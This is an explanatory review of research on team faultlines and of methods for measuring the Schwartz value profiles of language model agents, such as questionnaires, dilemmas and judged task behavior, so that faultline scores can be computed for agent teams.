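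Molleman calculated Fau and faultline distance for three sets of attributes. The demographic set was gender, age and whether the student had a part-time job. The ability set was school grades in languages, sciences, and human and social sciences. The personality set was the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness. The table shows how each score related to conflict and cohesion, as standardized regression weights. A weight of 0.21 means conflict was 0.21 standard deviations higher when the faultline score was one standard deviation higher.

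| Faultline | Strength and conflict | Distance and conflict | Strength and cohesion | Distance and cohesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | 0.21 | 0.29 | −0.31 | −0.28 |
| Ability | −0.02 | 0.04 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| Personality | −0.10 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

Only the four demographic weights are statistically significant. They are not fully independent, because conflict and cohesion correlated at −0.76 and so measured nearly the same thing. Part of the result may also have a mundane explanation. Molleman points out that a part-time job makes it harder to attend meetings. A team in which two members worked and two didn't could have quarreled over the timetable without anyone thinking in terms of subgroups.

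Of the three sets, personality is the closest to a value profile, since both are scores on a fixed list of traits that teammates can't see. Personality faultlines had no direct link to conflict. With 99 teams, the margin of error on a correlation is about ±0.2, so this result doesn't rule out a small effect. The students were also alike in many ways, and Molleman expected faultlines to matter more in a more varied population.

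Personality did seem to matter in teams with a lot of autonomy, meaning freedom to choose their own goals, methods and schedule. In those teams, greater distance between personality subgroups went with more conflict. Strong ability faultlines went with lower cohesion, also only when autonomy was high. Molleman argues that this is because members who have to decide everything together must talk and adjust to one another more, which brings out differences that a fixed routine would hide.

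The idea that autonomy makes faultlines more harmful is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. Molleman tested twelve combinations of autonomy with a faultline score, and two were significant. About one test in twenty would be significant by chance alone. According to van Knippenberg and colleagues, a 2007 study by Rico and others also found this effect. If the idea is right, value faultlines should matter most in agent teams that plan their own work and least in teams that follow a fixed script.

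Hidden traits can also affect a team without forming a faultline. *Personality and team performance* (Peeters, van Tuijl and colleagues) combined studies of the Big Five personality traits, with between 106 and 527 teams for each result. Teams performed worse when their members varied more in conscientiousness (−0.24) or agreeableness (−0.12). These are effects of diversity in a single trait, so a study of hidden faultlines has to control for the spread of each trait. Otherwise, it may attribute harm to the faultline that actually comes from, for example, two careless members.

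Molleman's results also support reporting distance separately from strength. For demographic faultlines, distance had more weight than strength in predicting conflict, and for personality faultlines in autonomous teams, only distance mattered. Van Knippenberg and colleagues report that a 2009 study by Bezrukova and others also found that faultlines did more damage when the subgroups were further apart. That study found some evidence that faultlines were less of a problem when members identified with the team as a whole. Van Knippenberg and colleagues also cite it as evidence that faultlines can form around informational differences, which are less visible than demographic ones.

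Molleman's method takes the maximum strength and the maximum distance separately, so the two numbers can come from different divisions of the same team. For agents, it would be better to choose one division first and then report both its strength and its distance.

### Top management teams and shared objectives

Van Knippenberg and colleagues tested whether a common goal weakens the effect of a faultline. They studied faultlines formed by gender, time on the team and functional background, such as finance or engineering, in the top management teams of 42 British manufacturing companies. They used the companies' productivity and profits over three years as outcomes, rather than asking the managers how well they worked together, and controlled for performance in the three years before.

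Adding the three possible two-attribute faultlines to the analysis explained a further 12.4% of the variation in productivity. Only one had a significant effect, with companies less productive when gender lined up with functional background in the team. None of the three predicted profitability, and the faultline that combined all three attributes predicted neither outcome. The pair that left out gender had no significant effect. Van Knippenberg and colleagues suggest that gender provides a stronger basis for subgroups because it divides people into two obvious categories and comes with widely shared stereotypes.

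The managers also answered 11 questions about whether their team's objectives were clear, worthwhile, attainable and shared. In teams that scored low on these questions (one standard deviation below average), a stronger faultline based on gender and time on the team went with lower productivity (slope −0.27). In teams that scored high, the slope was 0.15, not significantly different from zero. The pattern was the same for profitability and faultlines based on gender and functional background. Faultlines thus seemed to harm these teams only when members lacked shared objectives.

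This result comes from a small sample. Only 4% of the 248 managers who responded were women, or about ten people, so at most about ten of the 42 teams could have a gender faultline. Many of those faultlines must have separated one woman from a group of men, which is the lone-dissenter pattern again. The models that tested shared objectives also had about 20 predictors for 42 teams, so a few unusual companies can change the result. The pattern is plausible and fits Bezrukova's finding about identifying with the team, but the slopes are not precise.

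### Size, direction and cause

Even where the link between faultlines and conflict is real, it may be too weak to be of much use. In Molleman's study, the simple correlation between demographic faultline strength and conflict was 0.17, which became significant only in the regression that also included autonomy. A correlation r can be turned into a rough success rate. If both scores follow a normal distribution, the chance that a team with above-average faultline strength also has above-average conflict is

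1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. For a correlation of 0.17, the result is 55%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. For faultline distance, which correlated with conflict at 0.27, it is 59%. Someone who sets up a single team gains almost nothing from such a score. Someone who sets up thousands might still find it worthwhile, especially if changing a team's composition costs little.

Weak effects also make single studies unreliable. A study needs about 194 teams to detect a correlation of 0.2 four times out of five. Molleman studied 99 teams. Van Knippenberg and colleagues studied 42, so a correlation in their sample had to reach 0.31 to count as significant. Studies this small miss many real effects and tend to overestimate the ones they find. This is the main reason to give the meta-analysis more weight than any individual study.

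The results are also mixed. *The consequences of nationality and educational faultlines for project teams* notes that most studies find that faultlines disrupt teams, but some find benefits, and others find that moderate faultlines have a different effect from weak or strong ones. It suggests that researchers have wrongly treated all attributes as equally likely to divide people. Another possible explanation is that the effect depends on whether a faultline is activated, since a dormant one may do no harm and could even help.

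Both explanations are plausible, but researchers can use them to explain away almost any result. If a strong faultline does no damage, they can say afterwards that it was dormant or based on the wrong attributes. The theory makes a testable prediction only if researchers name the trigger before they see the outcome. Jehn and Bezrukova did this when they proposed that a group's pattern of entitlement (which members feel they deserve special treatment) can activate a faultline.

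It is also hard to show that faultlines cause conflict, because most of these studies only observe teams as they are. This is less of a problem for dormant faultlines based on age or sex, because a quarrel can't change either, although something else about the team, such as its timetable, could still explain the link. The evidence on personality is weaker, because Molleman's students described their personalities and their conflicts in the same questionnaire, and a bad week could have affected both sets of answers.

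Activation has the most serious problem, because members who are already arguing may start to see their team as two camps. The perceived division could then result from the conflict rather than cause it, and a mediation analysis of data from a single point in time can't distinguish between these possibilities.

Experiments can provide better evidence because the researcher decides how the differences line up. Homan (2008) compared teams with a faultline, teams whose differences cut across each other and teams with a shared identity. Van Knippenberg and colleagues cite this work as evidence that faultlines harm teams by disrupting the exchange and use of information. Thatcher and colleagues found a link between faultlines and worse performance in the laboratory studies they analyzed, which is consistent with this. But laboratory teams usually consist of strangers who work together once, so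 the result may not apply to colleagues who have had years to get used to one another. It may be more relevant to newly assembled teams of agents, which often have no shared history either.

### Watching teams instead of asking them

Questionnaires can exaggerate the link between activation and conflict when the same people report on both, because someone in a bad mood may see both subgroups and conflict. Studies also don't always find a link between composition and activation. Bahmani and colleagues found none in their negotiation teams when they used the usual weights.

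O. Szabó, Battiston and Koltai (2023), in *Faultlines, Familiarity, Communication*, filmed 40 teams in escape rooms instead of using questionnaires about teamwork. The 171 players, in teams of four or five, had an hour to solve a series of puzzles and get out, and 14 teams succeeded. The researchers calculated ASW from age, gender and education, which also identified each player's subgroup. Trained assistants watched the recordings and noted who communicated with whom, including through nods and gestures. The researchers then calculated, for each minute, the share of communication that was between members of different subgroups.

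Stronger faultlines reduced a team's chance of success only when the subgroups communicated with each other less than average. This finding is based on observed behavior and is close to what the activation account predicts. On its own, faultline strength had almost no correlation with success (0.09), in line with the meta-analysis. Success correlated much more strongly with ordinary diversity, at −0.50 for gender, −0.46 for education and −0.38 for age. However, only 14 teams succeeded, so the interaction between faultline strength and communication could easily change in a larger sample.

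The study measured success, not conflict, but its recordings also allow a direct check on whether members acted on their faultlines. The share of communication between subgroups was almost unrelated to faultline strength (the correlation was 0.03). If strong faultlines divided teams, that share should have been lower in teams with stronger faultlines.

On average, 59% of communication crossed the faultline. This is roughly what would happen if players ignored the subgroups, so it does not by itself indicate healthy cooperation. In a team of four divided into two pairs, four of the six possible pairings cross the faultline, so equal contact among all members would give 67%. Equal contact would give 60% in a team of five divided three against two, and 50% in a team of four with one member alone. If 55% of communication crosses the faultline, two pairs are therefore keeping somewhat to themselves,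 while a team of four with one member alone is mixing slightly more than it would under equal contact.

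## Why would lined-up attributes pull a group apart?

Psychologists have two main explanations for why a faultline would divide a team. The first is social categorization, in which people sort themselves and others into groups, such as "us engineers" and "those accountants". In self-categorization theory, as *Differentiation without Distancing* (Mäs and Flache, 2013) describes it, people then adjust their opinions and behavior to fit in with their own group and stand apart from the other. A faultline makes the sorting easier because a member sees the same people on the other side whichever attribute comes to mind.

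The other explanation is similarity attraction. People tend to like and spend more time with others who resemble them, which is known as homophily. Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016), in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, showed students in Groningen another person's opinion on an issue and asked how much they would probably like that person. The average rating was about 70 out of 100 for someone who agreed completely, and it fell by about 3 points for every 10 points of disagreement. This attraction can divide a team even if nobody thinks in terms of groups. If members mostly talk to similar colleagues and their attributes line up, the team ends up with two separate conversations.

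Neither explanation makes clear when likes and dislikes between pairs of people will split the whole team. Simulations can help, because researchers have to state every assumption to build one.

### The Flache and Mäs model

In *How to get the timing right*, Flache and Mäs (2008) simulated teams of 20 simple agents. Each agent has three fixed attributes, coded as −1 or 1, and four opinions about the team's work, each with any value from −1 to 1. Each agent i also has a weight wᵢⱼ for every other agent j, from −1 (hostile) to 1 (friendly). At each step, the computer picks an agent at random and updates either all its weights or all its opinions.

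The rule for weights is

wᵢⱼ = 1 − (Fᵢⱼ + Oᵢⱼ) / 7

where Fᵢⱼ is the sum of the differences between the two agents' fixed attributes, Oᵢⱼ is the sum of the differences between their opinions, and 7 is the number of attributes and opinions together. Each difference lies between 0 and 2, so the weight is 1 for identical agents and −1 for complete opposites. Similar agents get positive weights, which is homophily. The weight turns negative once the average difference exceeds half its maximum. Flache and Mäs call this heterophobia, a dislike of those who differ.

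The change in an opinion x is

Δxᵢ = (1 / 2C) × Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (xⱼ − xᵢ)

where C is the number of agents that i is in contact with. A positive weight pulls agent i towards j's opinion, which is influence. A negative weight pushes it away, which is rejection. To keep opinions on the scale, the model multiplies an upward change by (1 − xᵢ) and a downward change by (1 + xᵢ). For example, take an agent with an opinion of 0.2 whose only contact has an opinion of 0.6. With a weight of 0.62, the agent moves up to 0.30. With a weight of −0.24, it moves down to 0.14.

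Flache and Mäs measured faultline strength as the correlation between the fixed attributes. Each attribute split every team ten against ten, so all teams were equally diverse. The table compares a team with a strong faultline (a correlation of 0.8) with a team whose attributes mostly cut across each other (0.2). The weights are the averages the formula gives when opinions are random.

| Fixed attributes in common | Average starting weight | Pairs in the strong-faultline team | Pairs in the cross-cutting team |
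|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.62 | 64 | 18 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 24 | 72 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 30 | 72 |
| 0 | −0.24 | 72 | 28 |

The average weight over all 190 pairs is 0.17 in both teams, so the strong-faultline team has no less goodwill overall. But it has far more pairs with nothing in common, and agents on the same side mostly have the same opponents.

In a typical run, the cross-cutting team quickly reached complete consensus. A few pairs of agents may have had negative weights, but the two agents in each pair also shared many friendly contacts, whose pull was stronger than the push between them. In the strong-faultline team, agents moved towards the average opinion on their own side and away from the average on the other. After about 60 iterations, or about 30 opinion updates per agent, the team had split into two camps that held opposite views on all four issues and matched the faultline almost perfectly.

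Flache and Mäs ran the simulation 500 times at each of six levels of faultline strength. With no correlation between attributes, about 98% of runs ended in consensus, and with perfect correlation nearly all ended in a complete split. Intermediate outcomes were rare. About two-thirds of all 3,000 runs ended in a split, so moderate faultlines were often enough to cause one. Flache and Mäs chose settings that made a split hard to avoid when the faultline was at its strongest, so these rates don't predict how often real teams would split.

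### A split can start from uncorrelated opinions

The opinions in these runs were random at the start and unrelated to the fixed attributes, so the two sides of a strong faultline had no particular disagreement to begin with. Small chance differences between their average opinions were enough for them to end up disagreeing about everything, because the agents already had a reason to dislike the other side.

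In their earlier explanation, Lau and Murnighan seem to have assumed instead that similar members hold similar opinions from the beginning, and that discussion within each subgroup then makes those opinions more extreme. Flache and Mäs avoided assuming that similar members agree at the start, because that builds part of the result into the model. They first reported in *Why do faultlines matter?* (2008) that the model works without this assumption.

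This finding may not carry over fully to value faultlines. The simulated agents react directly to each other's fixed attributes, as people can react to age or sex. Language model agents can't see each other's value profiles, only what their teammates write and do, so a difference in values has to show up in opinions or behavior before it can affect how agents treat each other. Hidden attributes may therefore need the initial correlation, even though visible ones don't.

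The two explanations also make opposite predictions about what happens when similar members meet first. Flache and Mäs divided their 20 agents into four isolated groups of five and merged the groups after 250 iterations. When each group consisted of similar agents, its members settled on moderate opinions, and no more than 15% of teams split after the merger, even with the strongest faultline. By Lau and Murnighan's reasoning, similar members who talk only to each other should become more extreme, and the team should then tend to split after the merger. An experiment with real teams could show which prediction is right.

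Random groups of five did much worse. Even with no faultline, 46% of these teams ended in two opposed camps and only 16% reached consensus. In such a small group, a few chance disagreements can drive members to extremes, and those members then pull or push everyone else after the merger. A small team may therefore split by chance alone.

### Members who share attributes with both sides

Anthropologists noticed long ago that people with ties to both sides can settle a conflict. Mäs (2010), in *The diversity puzzle*, retells a case that Elizabeth Colson recorded among the Tonga in Africa, whose marriage rules scattered each clan over many villages. After a man killed a member of another clan, people from the victim's clan who lived in the same village as the killer's relatives negotiated a settlement.

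*In the Short Term We Divide, in the Long Term We Unite* (Mäs, Flache and colleagues, 2012) simulated the effect of such cross-cutting members. Each agent in the model holds four arguments from a pool of twenty, ten for a proposal and ten against. Its opinion is the average of those four, counting 1 for each pro and −1 for each con. At each event, an agent adopts one argument from a partner. If the argument is new to it, the agent drops the one it has gone longest without hearing. Although the model has no rejection, opinions can still become more extreme, because two agents that both lean slightly in favor of the proposal can give each other new arguments for it.

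Homophily enters through the choice of partner. The probability that agent i picks agent j is

simᵢⱼʰ / Σₖ simᵢₖʰ

where sim is the similarity of two agents, from 0 to 1, and h is the strength of homophily. At h = 5, the strongest setting in the study, an agent is 32 times as likely to pick a partner with a similarity of 0.8 as one with 0.4.

In a run with a perfect faultline, strong homophily and initial opinions that matched the attributes fairly well, the team of 20 split permanently within 3,400 events. A team with three cross-cutting members split faster, by event 705, but only temporarily. As Mäs and colleagues describe in an online appendix, one cross-cutting agent picked up an opposing argument around event 1,800 and passed it to a teammate, but it spread no further. After a similar exchange around event 11,800, the argument did spread, and the two sides began to converge. By event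 46,700, everyone agreed.

Every simulated team without a perfect faultline eventually reached consensus. This follows almost directly from the design, because a cross-cutting agent always has some chance of talking to either side, so a split can't last forever. The time to consensus is more informative. In the example, each agent had about 35 turns to adopt an argument before the team was fully split and about 2,300 before it fully agreed, so a team with a deadline might finish while still split.

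Even a perfect faultline often failed to produce a lasting split in this model. With strong homophily, 49.6% of runs ended in a lasting split when opinions and attributes strongly matched at the start, but only 1% did when there was no initial match. The result that a group can split even when opinions start out uncorrelated with attributes therefore depends on rejection.

Whether cross-cutting members can reunite a team also depends on what the model leaves out. The strong-faultline team in the Flache and Mäs model had the same three cross-cutting members but still split. Once such an agent has joined one camp, its weight for most of the other camp is −0.71, so contact pushes it further away. Mäs and colleagues acknowledge that real subgroups may ignore or reject people who fit neither side. When they made their simulated agents more prone to forget arguments that contradicted the agents'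 own opinions, splits became very likely.

### What the prediction requires of other agents

Agents that only move towards each other should converge, however strong their faultline is. Mäs and Flache explain that mathematicians have proved this for models in which agents average their opinions, unless some members are completely cut off from the rest. Averaging also can't produce an opinion more extreme than the ones the group started with.

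Homophily alone does little to change this. If agents ignore anyone whose opinion is more than a fifth of the scale away, they form separate clusters, but the clusters don't move further apart. Even a 1% chance of influence between agents in different clusters eventually brings the clusters together. The two sides move apart only if homophily is combined with rejection or with an exchange of arguments that makes like-minded agents more extreme.

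The evidence for rejection in people is weak. In the first of two experiments by Takács and colleagues, participants who differed from another person by 50 points on a 100-point scale moved about 10 points closer on average. In the second, the researchers tried to create dislike, for example by revealing that a partner had betrayed the participant in a game. After seeing the partner's opinion, participants moved away from it in about 9% of cases, compared with 7% when the researchers didn't try to create dislike, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But this was a mild test, because the average rating of the partner fell only from 60 to 57 out of 100, and participants had no reason to see the partner as a member of a rival group.

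Mäs and Flache tested the exchange of arguments with 96 people in groups of eight, who had to decide where to build a leisure center between two towns. Participants first interacted with the three others who leaned the same way. Exchanging arguments, they found, can drive two sides apart without any rejection. However, the researchers had distributed the arguments so that the only new ones a participant could receive in these early rounds supported their own side. The experiment therefore shows that the process can happen, but not how often it does in ordinary discussions.

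A group can split this way without a faultline. In one of their simulations, 100 agents with no fixed attributes started out neutral, each with five arguments for and five against, and very strong homophily still divided them into two opposed halves. This is another reason to check a split against the agents' value profiles before attributing it to a value faultline.

Experiments are needed to determine whether language model agents reject each other's views or mainly converge, but a team's design affects how easily arguments could split it. The simulated agents chose their partners and forgot old arguments. Without forgetting, every agent would eventually know all the arguments and hold a moderate opinion. If every message goes to the whole team and stays in each agent's context, the agents can't choose partners and have little chance to forget, so this kind of split is unlikely. It is more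 plausible in a team whose agents decide whom to message and regularly clear old messages to save space.

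## How can an agent's values be measured well enough to use in a faultline score?

Neither researchers nor other agents can see an agent's values directly. Researchers have to infer a value profile from what the agent writes or does, and different methods often produce different profiles for the same model. A profile is useful for a faultline score only if it is repeatable and is related to how the agent acts while working.

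### Schwartz's circle of values

Most research on the values of language models uses Schwartz's theory. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) describes values as broad goals that people need to survive, coordinate with others and keep their groups going. The theory's best-known version has ten values in four higher-order categories. The table lists the values in their order around a circle, so the last, universalism, is next to the first, self-direction.

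| Higher-order category | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (novelty and challenge), hedonism (pleasure) |
| Self-enhancement | achievement (success by social standards), power (control over people and resources) |
| Conservation | security (safety and stability), conformity (not upsetting others or breaking norms), tradition (respect for customs) |
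| Self-transcendence | benevolence (the welfare of people close to you), universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) |

Neighboring values are compatible because one action can serve both. For example, an agent that follows the release checklist exactly serves both security and conformity. Values on opposite sides of the circle conflict because pursuing one gets in the way of the other. Openness to change is opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. Schwartz treats the circle as a continuum that researchers can divide into as many values as they need, and a later version of his theory has 19.

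The 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40) describes 40 people in a sentence or two each, and respondents rate how similar each person is to themselves on a six-point scale. Averaging the ratings for each value's items gives ten scores, which form the agent's profile and its row in the faultline table. The Euclidean distance between two agents with profiles x and y is √Σ(xₖ − yₖ)², summed over the ten values.

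### Why plain distance can mislead

Some respondents give high ratings to everything. In *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, Borg and Bardi (2016) found that most pairs of values correlated positively in five samples of people, although the theory says that many values conflict. The dimension that captured the most variation in the scores correlated at 0.978 or higher with a person's average rating. Plain distance between two respondents' scores therefore partly measures the difference in how generously they use the scale.

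This can create a false faultline and hide a real one in the same team. In the made-up example below, A and B put conservation above openness, while C and D do the opposite. But A and C rate everything two points higher than B and D do.

| Agent | Openness | Self-transcendence | Conservation | Self-enhancement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
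| C | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

With these raw scores, Fau is 0.67, and the best division separates the generous raters, A and C, from B and D. The division that matches the agents' priorities explains only 0.33 of the variation. The usual remedy is centering, which means subtracting each respondent's average from all their scores, and the social science institute GESIS recommends it. After centering, A and B have identical profiles, as do C and D, and Fau is 1 for the division that matches their priorities.

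Borg and Bardi warn that centering may remove real information, because someone who rates every value low may care less about values overall. That information matters for predicting a person's well-being, but it seems less important for a faultline, since a team argues about which values should take priority, and centered scores measure those relative priorities.

Centering doesn't prevent double counting, because the circle builds in correlations between values. An agent that favors conservation over openness tends to score high on three values and low on three others, so the profile counts one difference six times. The opposition between self-enhancement and self-transcendence covers only four values. Suppose these two oppositions cut across each other in a team of four. With one score for each higher-order category, Fau is 0.5. With ten values it rises to 0.6, although the agents are the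 same. Because alignment within one opposition is expected, alignment across the two is more informative, as when the agents that favor conservation also favor self-enhancement.

Using ten scores can also hide a disagreement over a single value. If a team's members differ sharply on security but vary just as much, in unrelated ways, on each of the other nine values, security accounts for only a tenth of the total variation, and which division of the team scores highest will depend mostly on the other nine.

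The Mahalanobis distance discounts built-in correlations, with the drawbacks described earlier. Centered scores always add up to zero, so their covariance matrix has no inverse, and the researcher has to drop one of the ten values before computing the distance. The researcher can drop any of them, because the other nine determine it.

### Questionnaires

Questionnaires are easy to administer, and models answer them fairly consistently. Huang and colleagues gave PVQ-40 to ten models in five wordings, reordering the items on every run. A value's score varied across wordings by about 9% of its average. Translating the questionnaire into Chinese made little difference, and every model's scores on the two versions had a correlation of at least 0.95.

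Consistent answers to a questionnaire reveal little about what a model will do. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared two versions of the PVQ with the replies that eight open models were likely to give to real users. For each of 104 user queries, they calculated the probability each model assigned to five possible replies, and they used data from 681 people to identify which values each reply reflects. The two versions of the PVQ ranked a model's values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the correlation between PVQ-40 and the likely replies was only 0.31.

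One reason is that models can easily tell what the questions measure. A model can recognize that an item about never annoying anyone is about conformity, and then answer every conformity item the same way. When Song and colleagues rewrote the items to hide what they measured, the models' answers became less consistent. The replies themselves don't seem to cause the mismatch, because people's questionnaire profiles did predict which replies they identified with. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, also reports that models' self-ratings show social desirability bias, a tendency to choose the answer that sounds best.

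Q-sorts can fix the problem of generous raters, though not the problem of transparent questions. In a Q-sort, respondents place statements along a scale, which runs from −4 to 4 in *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026). A standard Q-sort allows a fixed number of statements at each position, so every respondent has the same average rating.

### Dilemmas

A dilemma makes the agent give up one value for another, which is closer to what happens when a team disagrees. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, wrote scenarios around 12 pairs of opposed values and asked each of ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Pro, 1,440 questions. They compared the resulting profiles with the same models' PVQ-40 answers, using centered scores. Benevolence and tradition scored higher in the dilemmas for all ten models, and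 conformity scored lower for nine. Conformity fell by an average of 0.99 points on a six-point scale, which is large enough to change which agents look alike.

Huang and colleagues found a similar gap. The correlation between a model's questionnaire profile and its choices in Reddit dilemmas averaged 0.32, compared with 0.41 for people, so people show the gap too. The dilemmas were also less sensitive to wording, with a variation of 2.5%. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, made no significant difference.

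The ten models' dilemma profiles were stable but also nearly identical to each other, which limits their use in a faultline score. The score requires differences between agents that are large compared with the variation within each agent. Dilemmas about the team's actual trade-offs are more likely to reveal such differences than general advice questions are.

The number of dilemmas also matters. Each of Huang and colleagues' questions offered actions for four of the ten values, so a given value appears in 40% of them. To estimate how often an agent chooses a value when it is available, to within a margin w and with 95% confidence, the number of questions must be at least

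1.96² × 0.25 / (0.4 × w²)

For a margin of 15 percentage points, this gives 107 questions, about as many as a person can answer in one session. For a margin of 5 points, it gives 961, which is too many to ask of a person, but an agent can easily answer them.

### Behavior in a task

The most direct evidence of an agent's values is what it writes while it works. A second model, the judge, usually reads each message and scores the values it reflects. The judge needs careful instructions, because an agent may claim to act out of benevolence without helping anyone. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) instructs the judge to rate only the recommendations, actions, trade-offs and reasoning in a text, and to ignore any mention of a value's name.

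Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, tested whether four models act on the values they state. For each request for advice, a model first said which of the ten values it would encourage or discourage. It then wrote a reply, and a judge scored the values in it. The match between stated and scored values ranged from 0.44 to 0.48, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets about 0.30. Some of the gap between these scores and 1 is probably measurement error, since the judge agreed with human annotators less well (0.62) than two annotators agreed with each other (0.81).

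Reasoning before replying made the match worse for three of the four models. GPT-4o often considered power, achievement and stimulation in its reasoning and then left them out of the reply. A researcher who wants to predict how teammates will react should therefore score the messages teammates receive, not the private reasoning behind them.

A model's answers also vary between repeated runs. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to predict the emoji in tweets, repeating each question five times at a low temperature. The answers to more than half of the questions were inconsistent. Emoji are a poor stand-in for values, but they also collected 150,000 answers on values from each of 106 models. They argue that a model's profile is a cloud of points rather than a single point. The spread was 0.08 for GPT-4.1 and 0.48 for Claude Opus 4.6, so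 some agents need many more runs than others.

Value scores averaged over many texts can be quite stable. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.87 between profiles from two different sets of prompts. That study measured five values derived from language models' own output, so the result may not carry over to Schwartz's ten. Small models may be harder to profile. In *Value Portrait* (2025), which covers 44 models, the smaller ones gave similar scores to all ten values. Centering such a flat profile leaves mostly noise.

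### Reading values off the persona

If a designer has told an agent to value security, the simplest value profile to use is the one in the prompt. This works fairly well when the persona names the value. *Teaching Values to Machines* tested seven models with prompts that, for example, asked the model to imagine being a person who greatly values power. Across these prompts, the models' questionnaire answers reproduced much of the circle of values found in people, with similarity scores mostly around 0.8. The links between values and behavior, such as choices about charity, also resembled the human ones, though less closely. However, most of the behavior measures were also questionnaires.

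Zhang, Xiao and colleagues tested personas by asking models to argue dilemmas as someone on one side or the other. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the score was highest with a persona that favored the value, lowest with one that opposed it, and in between with no persona.

Personas that only imply values are much less reliable. When Song and colleagues gave models demographic personas, their questionnaire answers shifted in ways that resembled human differences, but their likely replies to users did not. A designer who gives agents different ages and nationalities may therefore see a value faultline in their questionnaire answers that doesn't exist in the team's work.

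Even the layout of a persona can affect how an agent acts. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, described the same strategic player in prose, as a bullet list and as a table. In a repeated game where two players choose whether to cooperate, changing the format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points and another model's by 1 point. Checking that a persona has the intended effect before relying on it is therefore sensible. *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust* (2025) does this in a preliminary experiment for each of Schwartz's values.

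### What *Beyond Alignment* measured

Xu and colleagues call the diversity score described earlier, an average over all pairs of agents, pairwise diversity. They also calculated structural diversity, which averages over the shortest set of links that connects all the agents and so gives less weight to redundant distances. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

The 18 models came from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Qwen and Llama families. When five agents played people from five countries, pairwise diversity ranged from 20.4 for a Qwen2.5 model to 36.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 44.1 for people. The best team scored 29.6 on structural diversity, compared with 39.4 for people. Newer models were not reliably more diverse. For example, GPT-5.4 scored lower than the older GPT-5 mini. The true gap between agents and people is probably larger than these scores suggest, because even teams whose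 five agents all played people from China scored between 4.6 and 15.2.

Xu and colleagues also measured alignment, meaning how closely each agent's answers matched the majority answers in its country. The correlation between alignment and diversity was −0.12. With only 18 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.56 to 0.37, so a moderate relationship in either direction is possible. But alignment can't stand in for diversity. Agents running Grok 3 matched their countries' majority answers closely but varied little, while those running Gemini 2.5 Pro varied more and matched less closely.

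Even the small gain from mixing models, 1.65 points for the most diverse mixture, may be overstated. Because the agents answered independently, the researchers could score all 1.89 million ways of assigning 18 models to five countries, and the highest of so many noisy scores is partly luck. Another mixture gained 3.2 points of diversity and 1.2 of alignment over a comparable single-model team. Changing the countries didn't close the gap with people either. With three recent models, the most diverse choice of five countries out of 19 scored between 29.2 and 35.5, and the gap grew as the teams got larger.

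When agents saw the others' answers before answering again, all six teams tested became less diverse, by an average of 1.27 points. The loss was small, but no team regained its starting level over five rounds. In a final test, agents voted on which public projects to fund, and a high-diversity team spread its votes over more kinds of project than a low-diversity one. But the two teams represented different countries, whose priorities could explain the result.

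### Why diversity does not reveal a faultline

Like pairwise diversity in the three-person example, structural diversity doesn't capture which agents are close to which. The two teams below have six yes-or-no values each.

| Agent | Team with two pairs | Team without |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
| B | 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 0 0 |
| C | 1 0 1 1 1 0 | 0 0 1 1 0 0 |
| D | 1 0 1 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 0 1 1 |

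In both teams, two of the six distances between agents are short (√2) and the other four are long (2). Pairwise diversity is therefore 74 for both teams, and structural diversity is 66. But in the first team, the short distances are between A and B and between C and D, so the agents form two pairs. In the second, they are between A and B and between A and C, so A is equally close to two agents that are far from each other. The ASW is 0.29 for the first team and 0.15 for the second, which falls to 0.08 if we ignore divisions that isolate one agent.

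The same limitation applies to Xu and colleagues' results on mixing and interaction. A mixture that gains 1.65 points may or may not have a stronger faultline. A team that loses 1.27 points could be converging as a whole, or each subgroup could be converging internally while the distance between subgroups stays the same. A researcher with the agents' full answers could distinguish these possibilities by calculating both kinds of score.

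### Choices to make before calculating a score

The first step is to choose which values to include, which, like the choice of weights, should depend on the team's task. When the choice isn't clear from the task, the four higher-order categories are a reasonable default because they give the two oppositions equal weight. A researcher using ten values can get the same balance by multiplying each squared difference on the four self-enhancement and self-transcendence values by 1.5. If a questionnaire is the only option, the 57-item PVQ-RR is a reasonable choice because it is the most reliable of Schwartz's versions in people, with an average internal consistency of 0.77 compared with 0.57 for the 21-item version.

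To predict a split, researchers should measure each agent's values with the full prompt it will have at work, including its role. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) found that, in several small models, prompted and unprompted values share some internal mechanisms, but each also has its own. The part unique to prompted values made models follow instructions more closely in general, even in translation tasks. An unprompted profile is therefore a poor guide to how an agent with a persona will act, though it is still useful for finding out how much of a faultline comes from the model families.

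Each agent also needs at least two separate measurements. If two profiles of the same agent differ about as much as the profiles of two different agents, the score mostly reflects noise.

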